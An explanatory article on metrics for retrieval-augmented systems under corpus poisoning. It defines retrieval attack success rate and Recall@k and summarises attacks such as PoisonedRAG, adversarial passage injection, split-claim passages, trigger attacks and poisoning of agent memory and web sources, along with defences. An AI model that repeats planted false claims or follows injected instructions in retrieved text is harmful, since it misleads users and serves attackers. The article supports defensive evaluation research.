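# Retrieval attack success rate and Recall@k as joint measures of robustness and utility in retrieval-augmented systems

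## Retrieval-augmented systems and poisoned documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents from a collection and a language model uses them to answer a question. Operators use RAG to give a model material that its training data lacked, such as recent news or a company's internal manuals, and to tie answers to sources that readers can look up. It also gives anyone who can add a document to the collection some influence over the answers. Researchers who build defences at the search stage often report both the rate at which planted documents still reach the model and the share of genuine evidence that still does.

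### One query, from collection to answer

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" as its running example. The collection searched for an answer might be a copy of Wikipedia, cut into passages of about a paragraph each. A component called the retriever scores each passage on how well it matches the question and ranks the passages by score. The k highest-ranked passages, the top k, go into the model's prompt with the question and an instruction to answer from the context. The number k is usually small, and *PoisonedRAG* uses five, out of 2.7 million passages. If one of the five records that Sam Altman has run OpenAI since 2019, the model can answer "Sam Altman".

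The score can come from keyword search or from embeddings. Keyword search, for which BM25 is the standard formula, rewards passages that contain the words of the query and gives rare words more weight. It misses a passage that has "chief executive" where the query has "CEO". Dense retrieval gets round this with a neural network, the encoder, which turns each text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Training pulls texts of similar meaning close together. The score of document *d* for query *q* is then

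score(*q*, *d*) = sim( *f*(*q*), *g*(*d*) )

where *f* and *g* are the encoders for queries and documents (sometimes the same network) and sim is usually the dot product or the cosine of the two vectors. The cosine ignores the length of a vector. The dot product does not, so a document with a longer vector can score higher while pointing in the same direction. That small design choice has security consequences: Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found dot-product retrieval particularly vulnerable, because it leaves an attacker more room to optimise.

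*BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) compared ten retrieval systems on 18 datasets and found that BM25 was still hard to beat outside the neural systems' training data. Dense retrievers have since taken the lead on the standard benchmarks, as *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) notes, and most work on poisoning concerns them.

Many current systems search more than once per question, which makes a single top k harder to define. *Architecture Matters* (2026), which compares several designs under poisoning, defines "poison retrieved" separately for each. For an agent that issues several searches, it counts only poison returned by the first search. Another design expands its initial results to whole articles, typically about 2,600 passages, so a poisoned document can be absent from the initial results and still reach the model.

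### Gold documents

To check whether a retriever found the right documents, someone must first have marked which ones are relevant. A test collection supplies the documents, a set of queries and a list of the documents relevant to each query. The documents on that list are the gold documents.

Much of the poisoning literature relies on one such source, *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019). Google researchers took real, anonymised search queries of eight words or more and kept those with a Wikipedia page among the top five results. An annotator then looked at the question and that page, and marked the earliest paragraph, table or list with enough information to answer, or recorded that there was none. Annotators found such a passage for 49% of the questions. Four experts rechecked a sample and accepted 90% of the marked passages, though they had some reservation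 about roughly a third of those they accepted.

Thakur and colleagues turned this into a retrieval test by dropping, among others, the questions without an answer. That left 3,452 queries and 2,681,468 passages, with an average of only 1.2 gold passages per query. Any other passage that contains the same fact is unmarked and therefore scored as irrelevant. Thakur and colleagues measured the effect of such gaps on another collection, made up of COVID-19 research papers. BM25 initially scored 0.656 and a dense retriever called ANCE scored 0.654, on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1. After the team judged 980 missing query-document pairs, BM25 rose to 0.668 and ANCE to 0.735. A defence that swaps a gold passage for an unmarked one with the same content will likewise score lower than it should.

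### Corpus poisoning and its two conditions

Corpus poisoning means adding documents to the searched collection in order to change what the system retrieves or answers. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* describes a harmless demonstration from early 2026. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, published a blog post that ranked technology journalists by their skill at competitive hot-dog eating and put himself first, citing a championship that does not exist. Futurism reported that within 24 hours Google's Gemini and AI Overviews and OpenAI's ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, while Anthropic's Claude was not. The searched collection was the open web, which had no genuine pages on the topic for the systems to retrieve instead.

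Zou and colleagues give two conditions for an attack to succeed. The retrieval condition is that the poisoned document reaches the top k for the query. The generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's answer once the document is in its prompt. Claude may have done better because its search never returned Germain's post, or because the model received the post and discounted it. We would need a log of the search results to tell which.

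The same team also tried texts that met just one of the conditions. On Natural Questions, with five injected texts per question and a top five, the results were these:

| Injected text | Injected texts that reached the top 5 | Questions with the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question itself, with no claim | 100% | 3% |
| Random characters tuned to the retriever | 99% | 1% |
| A string tuned to the model but not to the retriever | 0% | 2% |
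| A false passage with no tuning for retrieval | 48% | 69% |
| PoisonedRAG, without access to the retriever | 96% | 97% |

In the fourth row, an ordinary false passage worked on most questions, even without changes to raise its ranking. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that need several passages, it worked on all of them.

Zou and colleagues state the generation condition rather strictly, requiring the text to produce the target answer when it is the only context. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) built a counterexample, an injected passage that leads to the attacker's answer only in combination with a legitimate passage already in the collection. This passage would fail the condition because it doesn't work alone, so it seems better to test whether a document changes the answer given everything else in the prompt.

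Whether a retrieved poisoned document misleads a model depends on the model. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) tested AI agents that consult written guides while solving security exercises. Some poisoned guides failed even when the agent was given them directly, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some that the older Opus 4 had accepted. When an attack failed in a full run, it was often because the agent retrieved the poisoned guide but reasoned that its claim was false.

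### The scale of the threat

Most later work uses the attack in *PoisonedRAG* (USENIX Security, August 2025) as a point of comparison. Zou and colleagues chose 100 factual questions from each of three datasets, picked a wrong answer for each question, and injected five texts per question into collections of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the system gave the chosen wrong answer for 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions, respectively, and the paper's headline figure is 90%.

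The attack added five texts to a collection of millions, but the model saw only five passages, and on Natural Questions an average of 4.8 of them were poisoned. The models tested also date from 2023. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues reran the attack on Natural Questions, its success rate was 62%, and it fell to 11% after they added more passages with the correct answer to the collection. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis on British building rules, found a rate of 22% at five passages per question. Different scoring explains part of the gap, since the thesis counted a success only if the correct value was missing from the answer, whereas Zou and colleagues counted any answer containing the target. Failed retrieval does not explain it, because even a single poisoned passage reached the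 model every time in the thesis.

### What attackers aim at and what they know

In PoisonedRAG, the attacker chooses the question and the wrong answer in advance. Other attacks target any query, like the random characters in the table, which appeared in the top five results for nearly every query but changed almost nothing. A third kind targets any query containing a certain word or phrase, usually to make the system refuse to answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested three of these trigger-based attacks on Natural Questions and found success rates of 99%, 35% and 0%.

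An attacker can also target a whole topic. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that search the web repeatedly and write a report. The agents kept returning to the same Reddit and Wikipedia pages for many different questions on one topic. Adding as few as 13 words to one such page could be enough for the attacker's content to appear in 57–76% of runs on the topic and be cited in 38–51% of the reports.

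Attackers also differ in what they know about the retriever. A white-box attacker can read its parameters, which is realistic when the operator uses a published model. A black-box attacker can neither read the parameters nor send the retriever test queries. This difference hardly mattered for PoisonedRAG. On Natural Questions, white-box access raised the share of injected texts in the top five from 96% to 100% and left answer-level success at 97%. The rerun by Zhang, Xin and colleagues also found little difference, 64% against 62%.

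The attacker's knowledge of the retriever matters more for detection. White-box attacks often search for odd strings of tokens that raise a document's retrieval score, and a filter on perplexity (how improbable a language model finds a text) catches these well. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that the same filter could not tell fluent poisoned documents from clean ones. A defence's attack success rate therefore applies to the attack tested and may not hold for others.

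### Where defences act

The earliest point at which to stop a poisoned document is before it enters the collection. He recommends that organisations admit documents, including official amendments, only through an authenticated and logged process. This is feasible for building regulations because someone can list the genuine documents. An agent that searches the open web has no such list, but it can refuse whole categories of source. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov found that excluding user-generated pages blocked their attack but made the reports worse.

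A second group of defences changes the ranking so that a poisoned document scores lower and falls out of the top k. Two examples, both from Pathmanathan and colleagues, are RAGPart, which averages the embeddings of a document's fragments to dilute a planted string, and RAGMask, which hides parts of a document to see whether its similarity to the query drops sharply. The extra computation is manageable because retrievers are much smaller than the models that write the answers.

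Other defences, such as *GuardRAG* (2026), leave the ranking unchanged and filter the retrieved set before passing it to the model. Filters that look for anomalies among the retrieved passages are less effective when most of the passages are poisoned, because the poisoned ones no longer stand out. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector of this type that makes the system abstain when the retrieval scores look suspicious. With one poisoned passage in the context, it intercepted 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's target. With five, it intercepted none.

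At the last stage, generation, one family of methods has the model answer from each retrieved document separately and then combines the answers, so that a single bad document is outvoted. Pathmanathan and colleagues object that this requires several gold documents in the top k, each sufficient on its own, and a separate model call for each document. Natural Questions falls far short of the first requirement, with 1.2 gold passages per query. Warning the model can backfire. When Dahal and Xiong added an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, the share of answers endorsing the attacker's claim rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA with one poisoned passage, as judged by a language model.

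### Why an attack rate needs a partner

The thesis tested all seven combinations of three layers of defence, and six met its threshold for a low attack success rate. Those that included a check on the generated answer met it by refusing 69–80% of the poisoned queries, and they lowered accuracy on a clean collection by up to 74 points. Judged by attack success rate alone, these combinations would have looked successful.

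The same thing can happen at the retrieval stage, where it is easier to see. A filter that discards every document has a retrieval attack success rate (the share of queries with a poisoned document in the top k) of zero, the best possible score. Its Recall@k (the share of the gold documents that reach the top k) is also zero, and only this second measure shows that the filter is useless.

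## Retrieval attack success rate: how often poisoned documents reach the top k

When a defence lets some poisoned documents through, its retrieval attack success rate depends on what counts as a successful attack. The usual rule counts one poisoned document among five results as a success, but several alternative rules do not.

### The standard definition

Let *Q* be the set of test queries, *T*ₖ(*q*) the k highest-ranked documents for query *q*, and *P* the set of poisoned documents. Then

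retrieval ASR@*k* = (1 / |*Q*|) · Σ 1[ *T*ₖ(*q*) ∩ *P* ≠ ∅ ]

where the sum runs over all queries in *Q*. The term 1[…] is an indicator. It equals 1 if the top k contains at least one poisoned document, which makes *q* an exposed query, and 0 otherwise. The rate is the share of exposed queries.

The definition comes from *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023). Earlier attackers edited existing passages to raise their rank for one or a few queries, and researchers scored those attacks passage by passage. Zhong's team instead injected new passages meant to be retrieved for queries the attacker had never seen, so it needed a score for the whole retriever. The team optimised 50-token strings against a set of training queries, added them to the collection, and counted the held-out test queries with at least one such string in the top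 20. With Contriever, a dense retriever pre-trained without labelled question-passage pairs, a single string reached the top 20 for 84.2% of Natural Questions queries, and at least one of ten strings did so for 98.1%. With DPR, a dense retriever trained on Natural Questions, at least one of ten strings reached the top 20 for only 3.8% of queries, and at least one of fifty did so for 18.8%.

Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, reran the original code with five random seeds and got similar rates for Contriever, 80.1% and 97.2%. But for a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO, a dataset of web-search questions, they measured 48.4% with one string, while the original paper has 0.5%. They suspect a typo, but their figures for this retriever were higher than the original ones in all six settings they tried, which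 a single typo would not explain.

The definition is still used with newer retrievers. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) injected 50 such strings into Natural Questions and found a top-20 rate of 94.8% for Contriever, compared with 5.2% for Qwen3 and 0.0% for GTE, two retrievers built on large language models.

These low rates apply to one kind of attack. Zhong and colleagues could not expose a single query under BM25, even with strings optimised for it. But in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026), BM25 was the most exposed of three retrievers, because the poisoned passages in that study repeat the words of the question.

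### How k changes the rate

For a fixed ranking, retrieval ASR@*k* never falls as *k* increases, because a longer list of results includes everything in the shorter one. If *r*(*q*) is the rank of the first poisoned document for query *q*, retrieval ASR@*k* is the share of queries with *r*(*q*) ≤ *k*. Plotted against *k*, this share is the cumulative distribution of *r*(*q*).

The top-20 rates above are therefore upper limits for a system that passes only five passages to its model, and the rate at five could be much lower. Pereira and colleagues estimated how the rate changes over a small range of k by running 432 combinations of dataset, retriever, k, language model and other settings, then fitting a regression to the results. Compared with k = 2, the rate was on average about 4 percentage points higher at k = 3 and about 9 points higher at k = 5.

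None of this necessarily holds for a defence whose behaviour depends on k. *GuardRAG* fetches twice as many candidates as the model would normally receive, groups them by similarity and removes the most suspicious group. A larger k adds candidates, which can change the groups. A poisoned document that survives at k = 5 may be removed at k = 10, or the reverse, so such a defence needs a separate measurement at each k.

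### Other rules for a success

The standard rule does not account for how many poisoned documents reach the top k or where they rank. In an example with k = 5, an attacker injects three poisoned documents for each of four queries. The result lists, best result first, are GGNNN, PGNNN, PPPGN and NNPNN, where G is a gold document, P is a poisoned one and N is neither.

| Rule | Value for the four lists | Effect of a larger k on a fixed ranking |
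|---|---|---|
| At least one poisoned document (standard) | 0.75 | Rises or stays level |
| Poisoned document at rank 1 | 0.50 | None |
| Poisoned document in the top k, above every gold document | 0.75 | Rises or stays level |
| Share of injected documents retrieved | 0.42 | Rises or stays level |
| Poison occupancy | 0.25 | Can go either way |
| Poisoned majority | 0.25 | Can go either way |
| At least three poisoned documents | 0.25 | Rises or stays level |
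| All results poisoned | 0 | Falls or stays level |
| Mean rank of the first poisoned document, exposed queries only | 1.67 | Rises or stays level |

*POISONCRAFT* (2025) and *AgentPoison* (2024) both report an "ASR-r", but they define it by rules at opposite ends of this table. In POISONCRAFT, it is the percentage of queries that retrieve at least one poisoned sample, which would give 0.75 here. In AgentPoison, every retrieved item must be poisoned, which would give 0. AgentPoison uses the stricter rule because it targets agents that look up stored examples, and some of these agents filter the results again. One of them, Agent-Driver, has a language model pick the single most relevant item, so an attacker can be sure of success only if every retrieved item is poisoned. The stricter rule is sensible for showing that an attack works but far too lenient for judging a defence, because replacing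 one of five poisoned results with a clean passage would take the rate for that query from 1 to 0.

#### Counting how much poison arrives

Two of the rules start from the same count. The four lists contain 0, 1, 3 and 1 poisoned documents, an average of 1.25. Dividing by the three injected documents gives the share of injected documents retrieved, 0.42. Dividing by the five places gives poison occupancy, 0.25. Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, a defence that reranks the results, report the first of these as the "poison recall rate":

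poison recall rate@*k* = mean over *q* of |*T*ₖ(*q*) ∩ *P*(*q*)| / |*P*(*q*)|

where *P*(*q*) is the set of documents injected for query *q*. They report it next to the standard rate, which they call the "poison hit rate". Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, report occupancy under the name "dominance":

dominance@*k* = mean over *q* of |*T*ₖ(*q*) ∩ *P*| / *k*

When the attacker injects k documents per query, the share of injected documents that reach the top k equals the share of the model's retrieved context that they fill. PoisonedRAG injected five texts per question and retrieved five, so its 96% on Natural Questions is the value of both.

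When an attacker injects fewer than k documents, occupancy has a ceiling. One injected document can fill at most a fifth of the top five, however well the attack works. Occupancy is useful for measuring how much of the prompt an attacker controls. The share of injected documents retrieved better shows whether a defence pushes down every poisoned document or only some.

Each number limits the standard rate but doesn't determine it. The standard rate is at least the occupancy and at most k times the occupancy. GuardRAG's "poisoned document filtering rate", the share of retrieved poisoned documents that the defence removes, also limits the standard rate. On MS MARCO, with five poisoned documents retrieved for each of 100 queries, *GuardRAG* removed 95% of PoisonedRAG's passages, leaving 25 of the 500. Those 25 could be in the results of as many as 25 queries or as few as five, so the retrieval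 attack success rate after filtering was between 5% and 25%.

#### Counting where the poison ranks

Position matters most when a system uses or displays only its best result. The rank-1 rule is the standard rate at k = 1. Pereira and colleagues report the rank itself, which revealed an effect largely absent from the standard rate. When they tested systems that search two copies of a document collection, the standard rate stayed high whether or not the second copy was clean. But a clean second copy pushed the poisoned document down by about 1.7 places on average, and poisoning the second copy as well reversed nearly all of that drop.

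Average poison rank excludes unexposed queries, because a poisoned document has a rank only if the retriever returned it. The average can therefore move closer to the top when a defence removes poison. In the four lists, the first poisoned documents are at ranks 1, 1 and 3, with a mean of 1.67. If a defence removed the poison from NNPNN, the mean would fall to 1.0, even though no poisoned document had moved up. Averaging the reciprocal of the rank, with zero for unexposed queries, avoids this problem, and the score falls from 0.58 to 0.50. The same exclusion probably explains why mean poison rank in the regression rose by about 0.8 between k = 2 and k = 5, since a deeper search includes poison at ranks 4 and 5 that a shallow one would leave out.

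A related measure, the score margin, is the similarity score of the highest-scoring poisoned document minus that of the highest-scoring clean one. Since documents are ranked by score, the margin is positive exactly when a poisoned document is at rank 1, and a margin near zero means the two scores were close. BM25 scores have no fixed upper limit, while cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so margins from different retrievers are comparable only after the scores are converted to a common scale.

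The clean document in this margin can be gold or non-gold. Comparing poison with gold directly is closer to what a user cares about, but it requires deciding how to score lists like NNPNN, which have no gold document in the top five. The table treats the missing gold document as ranked below the poisoned one. Requiring both documents to appear in the top five would lower the value from 0.75 to 0.50.

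#### Thresholds

A majority rule suits systems that choose an answer by counting one vote per retrieved document. When k is even, the rule needs a convention for ties.

GuardRAG uses a different threshold, counting a retrieval attack as successful only when at least three poisoned documents enter the top ten candidates. In tests of two attacks designed to evade the defence, this happened for 100% and 93% of attempted queries. This confirms that multiple altered passages still reached the defence, so failed retrieval could not explain a low answer-level success rate. As a measure of exposure, however, the rule would miss the cases where GuardRAG is weakest. The defence removes only groups of three or more documents, so two poisoned documents will normally pass through to the model, yet the query counts as a failed attack.

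Some attacks need more than one document to work. In *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker splits a false claim across two passages, neither of which connects the question to the wrong answer by itself. Retrieving only one of them is close to harmless, so the standard rate would overstate the danger. The paper instead reports how often the retriever returned both passages, one or neither. With Contriever, it returned both for every query on Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

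### Whose poison counts

Zhong and colleagues optimised each injected string for a group of similar training queries, not for a particular test query, so *P* is one set and retrieving any member of it counts as a success. PoisonedRAG and similar attacks prepare separate documents for each question. A test collection may then hold poisoned documents for 100 questions at once, and a search for one question can return a document written to mislead on another.

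Yin and colleagues count only the documents injected for the query at hand, whereas Lu and colleagues count any injected document and call their measures "any-poison" metrics. In Lu and colleagues' tests, each of 100 questions had one poisoned document, and the model received the top five results. On Natural Questions, ToxicRAG's occupancy was 0.47, or an average of 2.35 poisoned documents per query. At most one of these could have been written for the question being asked, so more than half of them were written for other questions.

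The small collection is the likely reason. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only the gold passages of the sampled questions, between 115 and 127 of them, plus the 100 poisoned documents. Five documents drawn at random from such an index would give an occupancy of about 0.45 and include at least one poisoned document about 95% of the time. All five attacks in the comparison scored a perfect 1.00 on the standard rule, but that is almost no evidence of how effective they are. Under the rank-1 rule, their rates ranged from 0.47 to 0.90, but ranking the attacks by these rates reversed their ranking by answer-level success for all four models tested.

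On MS MARCO, where the index held 9,139 clean passages, the any-poison rates ranged from 0.66 to 0.88. ToxicRAG had the lowest rate and an occupancy of 0.14, or about 1.1 poisoned documents per exposed query. Poison written for other questions had mostly disappeared from the results. In a collection of millions, the two ways of counting should usually agree unless the test questions cover similar topics.

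A small collection can distort the hit rate even when only a query's own poison is counted. Yin and colleagues gave each query a pool of 50 clean passages plus its poison and measured hit rates for k up to 50. At k = 50, a query counts as unexposed only if every clean passage ranks above every poisoned one. With ProGRank, the hit rate at this depth was around 30% on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, so the defence ranked all the clean passages first for about 70% of queries. This is a demanding test of the reranking, but it does not estimate how often poison would reach the top 50 of a full collection, where far more clean passages could fill those places.

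For an attack on chosen questions, the relevant count includes only poisoned documents written for the query being tested, because a false passage about another topic will rarely change the answer. Counting any poisoned document suits attacks on arbitrary queries and defences meant to keep all untrusted text away from the model. An experimenter who records which query each document was written for can report both counts.

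### The choice of denominator

The standard rate divides by all test queries, including those on which the attack could not have succeeded. Operators need this rate to estimate exposure, but it shows whether a defence works only when compared with the undefended rate. For example, a single string from Zhong and colleagues reached the top k for 0.0% of Natural Questions queries under DPR, so any defence tested in that setting would have a perfect score.

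Dividing by a subset answers a narrower question. The bypass rate in *InceptionRAG* covers only attacks that produced the wrong answer without a defence, and gives the share of them that still do so with the defence switched on. It is an answer-level measure, but the same choice arises at the retrieval stage, where one could divide by the queries that were exposed before the defence. The two denominators can rank attacks differently. On HotpotQA, Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that keeps the largest set of passages that do not contradict one another:

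| Attack | Success without defence, all queries | Success with defence, all queries | Bypass rate, initially successful attacks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 76.2% | 65.0% | 86.6% |
| InceptionRAG | 90.3% | 78.6% | 85.5% |

InceptionRAG misled the defended system on more queries, but PoisonedRAG kept a slightly larger share of its initial successes. The middle column matters more for choosing a defence, because the bypass rate doesn't show how often the attack worked initially.

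The two kinds of rate can be checked against each other, because the defended success rate must be at least the undefended rate multiplied by the bypass rate. For InceptionRAG on Natural Questions, against a filter based on the model's attention scores, the paper reports an undefended success rate of 88.0% and a bypass rate of 90.4%. The defended rate should then be at least 79.6%, but the paper reports 72.3%, so these figures cannot all describe the same set of runs.

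A metric's name may not show which cases are in its denominator. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a study of agents that store notes between sessions, defines a "retrieval success rate" over only those test cases in which the malicious instruction had already entered the agent's memory. The rate is the share of those cases in which the agent's later response reflects the instruction, so it is closer to an answer-level rate than a retrieval rate. If an attack planted its instruction in 40 of 100 cases and the agent followed it in 36 of those, this rate would be 90%, although the whole attack worked in only 36% of cases.

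### What a hit leaves out

Retrieval ASR@k counts an attack as successful regardless of what the retrieved poisoned document says. Most of the strings in Zhong and colleagues' experiments were meaningless and unlikely to mislead a reader. When the same team made each string begin with a fixed sentence promoting a conspiracy theory, the top-20 rate for Contriever on Natural Questions fell from 84.2% to 11.7% with one string, and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten. Rates for meaningless strings can therefore greatly overstate how far an attacker could spread a particular claim. They also don't measure whether a model would repeat the claim.

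The average also gives every test query the same weight, so an attack that succeeds on one very common question scores lower than one that succeeds on two questions users rarely ask. Calculating the rate requires knowing which documents are poisoned. Experimenters know because they injected them, but the operator of a live system would have to find the poisoned documents first or plant test documents instead.

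Finally, the rate doesn't measure whether genuine evidence was retrieved. PGNNN and NNPNN each count as one exposed query with one poisoned document, but only PGNNN gives the model a gold document that could contradict the poison.

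## Recall@k: how much of the needed evidence reaches the top k

Recall@*k* is the usual measure of how much genuine evidence a defence leaves in place. It is the share of a query's gold documents that appear in the top *k*, averaged over queries. The literature also uses "recall" for at least four other quantities, so the formula in each paper is worth checking.

### Share of the gold documents, or at least one

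Let *G*(*q*) be the set of gold documents for query *q*, and let *Q* and *T*ₖ(*q*) again stand for the test queries and the top k. Then

Recall@*k* = (1 / |*Q*|) · Σ |*T*ₖ(*q*) ∩ *G*(*q*)| / |*G*(*q*)|

gold hit rate@*k* = (1 / |*Q*|) · Σ 1[ *T*ₖ(*q*) ∩ *G*(*q*) ≠ ∅ ]

Experimenters leave out queries without any gold document, since the first formula would divide by zero.

The four lists from the previous section, GGNNN, PGNNN, PPPGN and NNPNN, contain 2, 1, 1 and 0 gold documents. If the collection holds 2, 2, 4 and 1 gold documents for these queries, the shares retrieved are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and Recall@5 is their mean, 0.44. Three of the four lists contain at least one gold document, so the gold hit rate is 0.75.

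Gold hit rate has the same form as the standard retrieval attack success rate, with gold documents in place of poisoned ones. Papers also call it top-k accuracy or recall. The evaluation of RAGPart calls it "success rate", which is easy to mistake for the attacker's success. Gold hit rate is never lower than Recall@*k*, and for a fixed ranking neither measure falls as *k* increases.

Gold hit rate and recall are identical when every query has exactly one gold document. MS MARCO comes close to this. In *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021) found one labelled passage for 6,590 of the dataset's 6,980 development queries, and no more than four for any query. The two measures can therefore differ by at most about 4 percentage points on that set. They can differ much more on HotpotQA, which has two gold passages per question. If a defence always removed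 one of the two but kept the other, the gold hit rate would be perfect while recall would be 0.5, and many of the questions would become unanswerable.

### More gold documents than places

Recall@*k* cannot reach 1 if a query has more than *k* gold documents. Thakur and colleagues give the example of a query with 500 relevant documents, for which even a perfect top 100 has a recall of only 0.2. One of the BEIR datasets, a collection of COVID-19 papers, has 494 relevant documents per query on average. For such datasets they use a capped version:

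capped recall@*k* = (1 / |*Q*|) · Σ |*T*ₖ(*q*) ∩ *G*(*q*)| / min(*k*, |*G*(*q*)|)

With the cap, a perfect top k scores 1. But for a query with at least *k* gold documents, capped recall is the share of the top k that is gold, which is normally called precision. It can also fall as *k* grows. If a query has four gold documents, and its first result is gold but its second is not, capped recall is 1 at *k* = 1 and 0.5 at *k* = 2.

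The cap makes no difference to the four example lists, because none of the queries has more than five gold documents. It also rarely matters for Natural Questions or MS MARCO at the usual cutoff of five.

### Three other quantities called recall

#### Overlap with an exact search

Comparing a query with millions of embeddings is slow, so many vector indexes sort the embeddings into cells and search only the cells nearest the query. Engineers then use "recall" for the share of the true nearest neighbours that this shortcut finds. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, divided the 2.7 million passages of Natural Questions into 6,550 cells and compared the top five from each setting with the top five from an exhaustive search:

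| Cells searched | Recall@5 against exhaustive search |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 0.98 |
| 32 | 0.98 |

This measure does not use relevance labels, so an index can score 1.0 and still return none of the gold passages if the encoder ranks them poorly.

Mohanty and colleagues argue that lower recall also helps an attacker, because clean passages drop out of the results while the poisoned ones, which lie close to the query, remain. They calculate the poisoned share of the results as *n* / (*n* + *r*(*k* − *n*)), where *n* is the number of poisoned passages in the results and *r* is the recall. For one poisoned passage among five, this raises the share from 0.20 to about 0.26 when the index searches only one cell. However, the formula assumes that nothing replaces the lost passages. A cell holds about 400 passages on average, so even a one-cell search can normally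 fill all five places. The replacements would match the query less well, but the poisoned share would rise only if some of them were also poisoned.

#### Presence of the answer string

Some question-answering studies check whether any passage in the top k contains the correct answer as a string, instead of using gold labels. This counts useful passages that nobody labelled, but also accidental matches, which are common when the answer is a short number such as "4".

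Poisoning makes string matching even less reliable. The poisoned texts in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mention the correct answer in order to dismiss it as outdated. A string match would count them as evidence for that answer, even though they are meant to suppress it.

#### Recall of poisoned texts

That paper also reports a "recall", defined as the share of injected texts that reach the top five. Unlike gold recall, a high value is good for the attacker. The paper's attack, CorruptRAG, scores 0.98 on Natural Questions, and because it injects one text per query, this number equals the retrieval attack success rate. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tested a defence that rewords the query before the search. The recall of PoisonedRAG's texts fell from 0.99 to 0.91, a small success for the defence.

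### Order within the top k

Recall@*k* is the same whether the gold documents come first or last in the top *k*, but two common alternatives depend on order. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages 1/*r* over the queries, where *r* is the rank of the first gold document, and a query scores zero if no gold document is retrieved. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) uses every gold document in the list. In its simplest form, a gold document at rank *i* contributes 1/log₂(*i* + 1), and the total is divided by the highest total possible for that query.

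If the first example list changes from GGNNN to NNNGG, the scores are as follows:

| Measure | Original lists | First list reordered |
|---|---|---|
| Gold hit rate@5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Recall@5 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| MRR@5 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| nDCG@5 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

(Recall and MRR agree in the first column by coincidence.)

A language model receives the whole top k, so order may matter less to it than to a person reading down a page of results. In *How Important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?*, Schwartz, Vasilyev and Sawaya (2025) tested how well several measures predict the quality of the final answer. GPT-4o-mini wrote answers from the top k and scored each from 1 to 5 against an answer based on all the relevant documents. The F measure, which combines precision and recall and ignores order, usually tracked these scores better than nDCG. The exception was a set of research abstracts,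 where nDCG could do better once k was well above the number of relevant documents.

This gives only moderate support for using recall for retrieval-augmented systems. The comparison set the F measure's weight between precision and recall to the value that gave the best correlation, an advantage nDCG did not have. Even the best measure in each setting had a rank correlation of only 0.22 to 0.60 with the answer scores.

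On the research abstracts, answers were best when k was close to the number of relevant documents. Increasing k can raise recall and never lowers it, but it also brings in irrelevant passages, which may make the model's answers worse.

### Redundancy and sufficiency

The third example query has four gold documents, and its list contains one of them, so its recall is 0.25. That one document gives the model everything it needs if all four state the same fact, but only a quarter of what it needs if each supplies one step of an argument. Recall@*k* is the same in both cases because it only counts documents.

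A recall of 1 doesn't guarantee an answer. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, asked language models to judge whether a set of documents supported the core of a reference answer, using 858 questions from multi-turn conversations. When given exactly the gold documents, the main judge still found 59 of the 858 sets insufficient, and a second judge found 56. Some of these verdicts are probably mistakes, so we can't take 7% as the true rate of insufficient gold sets.

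### Missing labels

The opposite error is more common, and more serious for judging defences: Recall@*k* gives no credit for relevant documents that nobody has labelled.

#### How many labels are missing

For each MS MARCO question, an assessor looked at ten passages from Bing's results and marked one, or sometimes more, that contained an answer, but was not asked to find them all. Arabzadeh and colleagues ran a neural ranking system on the 6,980 development queries, and it ranked an unlabelled passage first for 5,112 of them. Crowd workers compared this passage with the labelled one and preferred the unlabelled passage in 2,996 cases, or 59%. A preference does not prove that a passage answers the question, but so many would be unlikely if the unlabelled passages were mostly irrelevant. RocketQA, which describes a dense retriever, reports a manual check of top-ranked unlabelled MS MARCO passages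 that found 70% to be relevant.

The number of labelled passages also depends on how thoroughly annotators search. *DuReader-retrieval*, a Chinese dataset, has an average of 2.57 labelled passages per training query, which annotators chose from the top five results of one search engine. For the development queries, they chose from the results of more and stronger retrievers, and *Hard Negatives or False Negatives* (2022) reports an average of 4.93. *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track* (2025), which covers a yearly retrieval competition, reports that judgments became less complete because the passage collection grew more than 15-fold while the budget for human judgments hardly changed.

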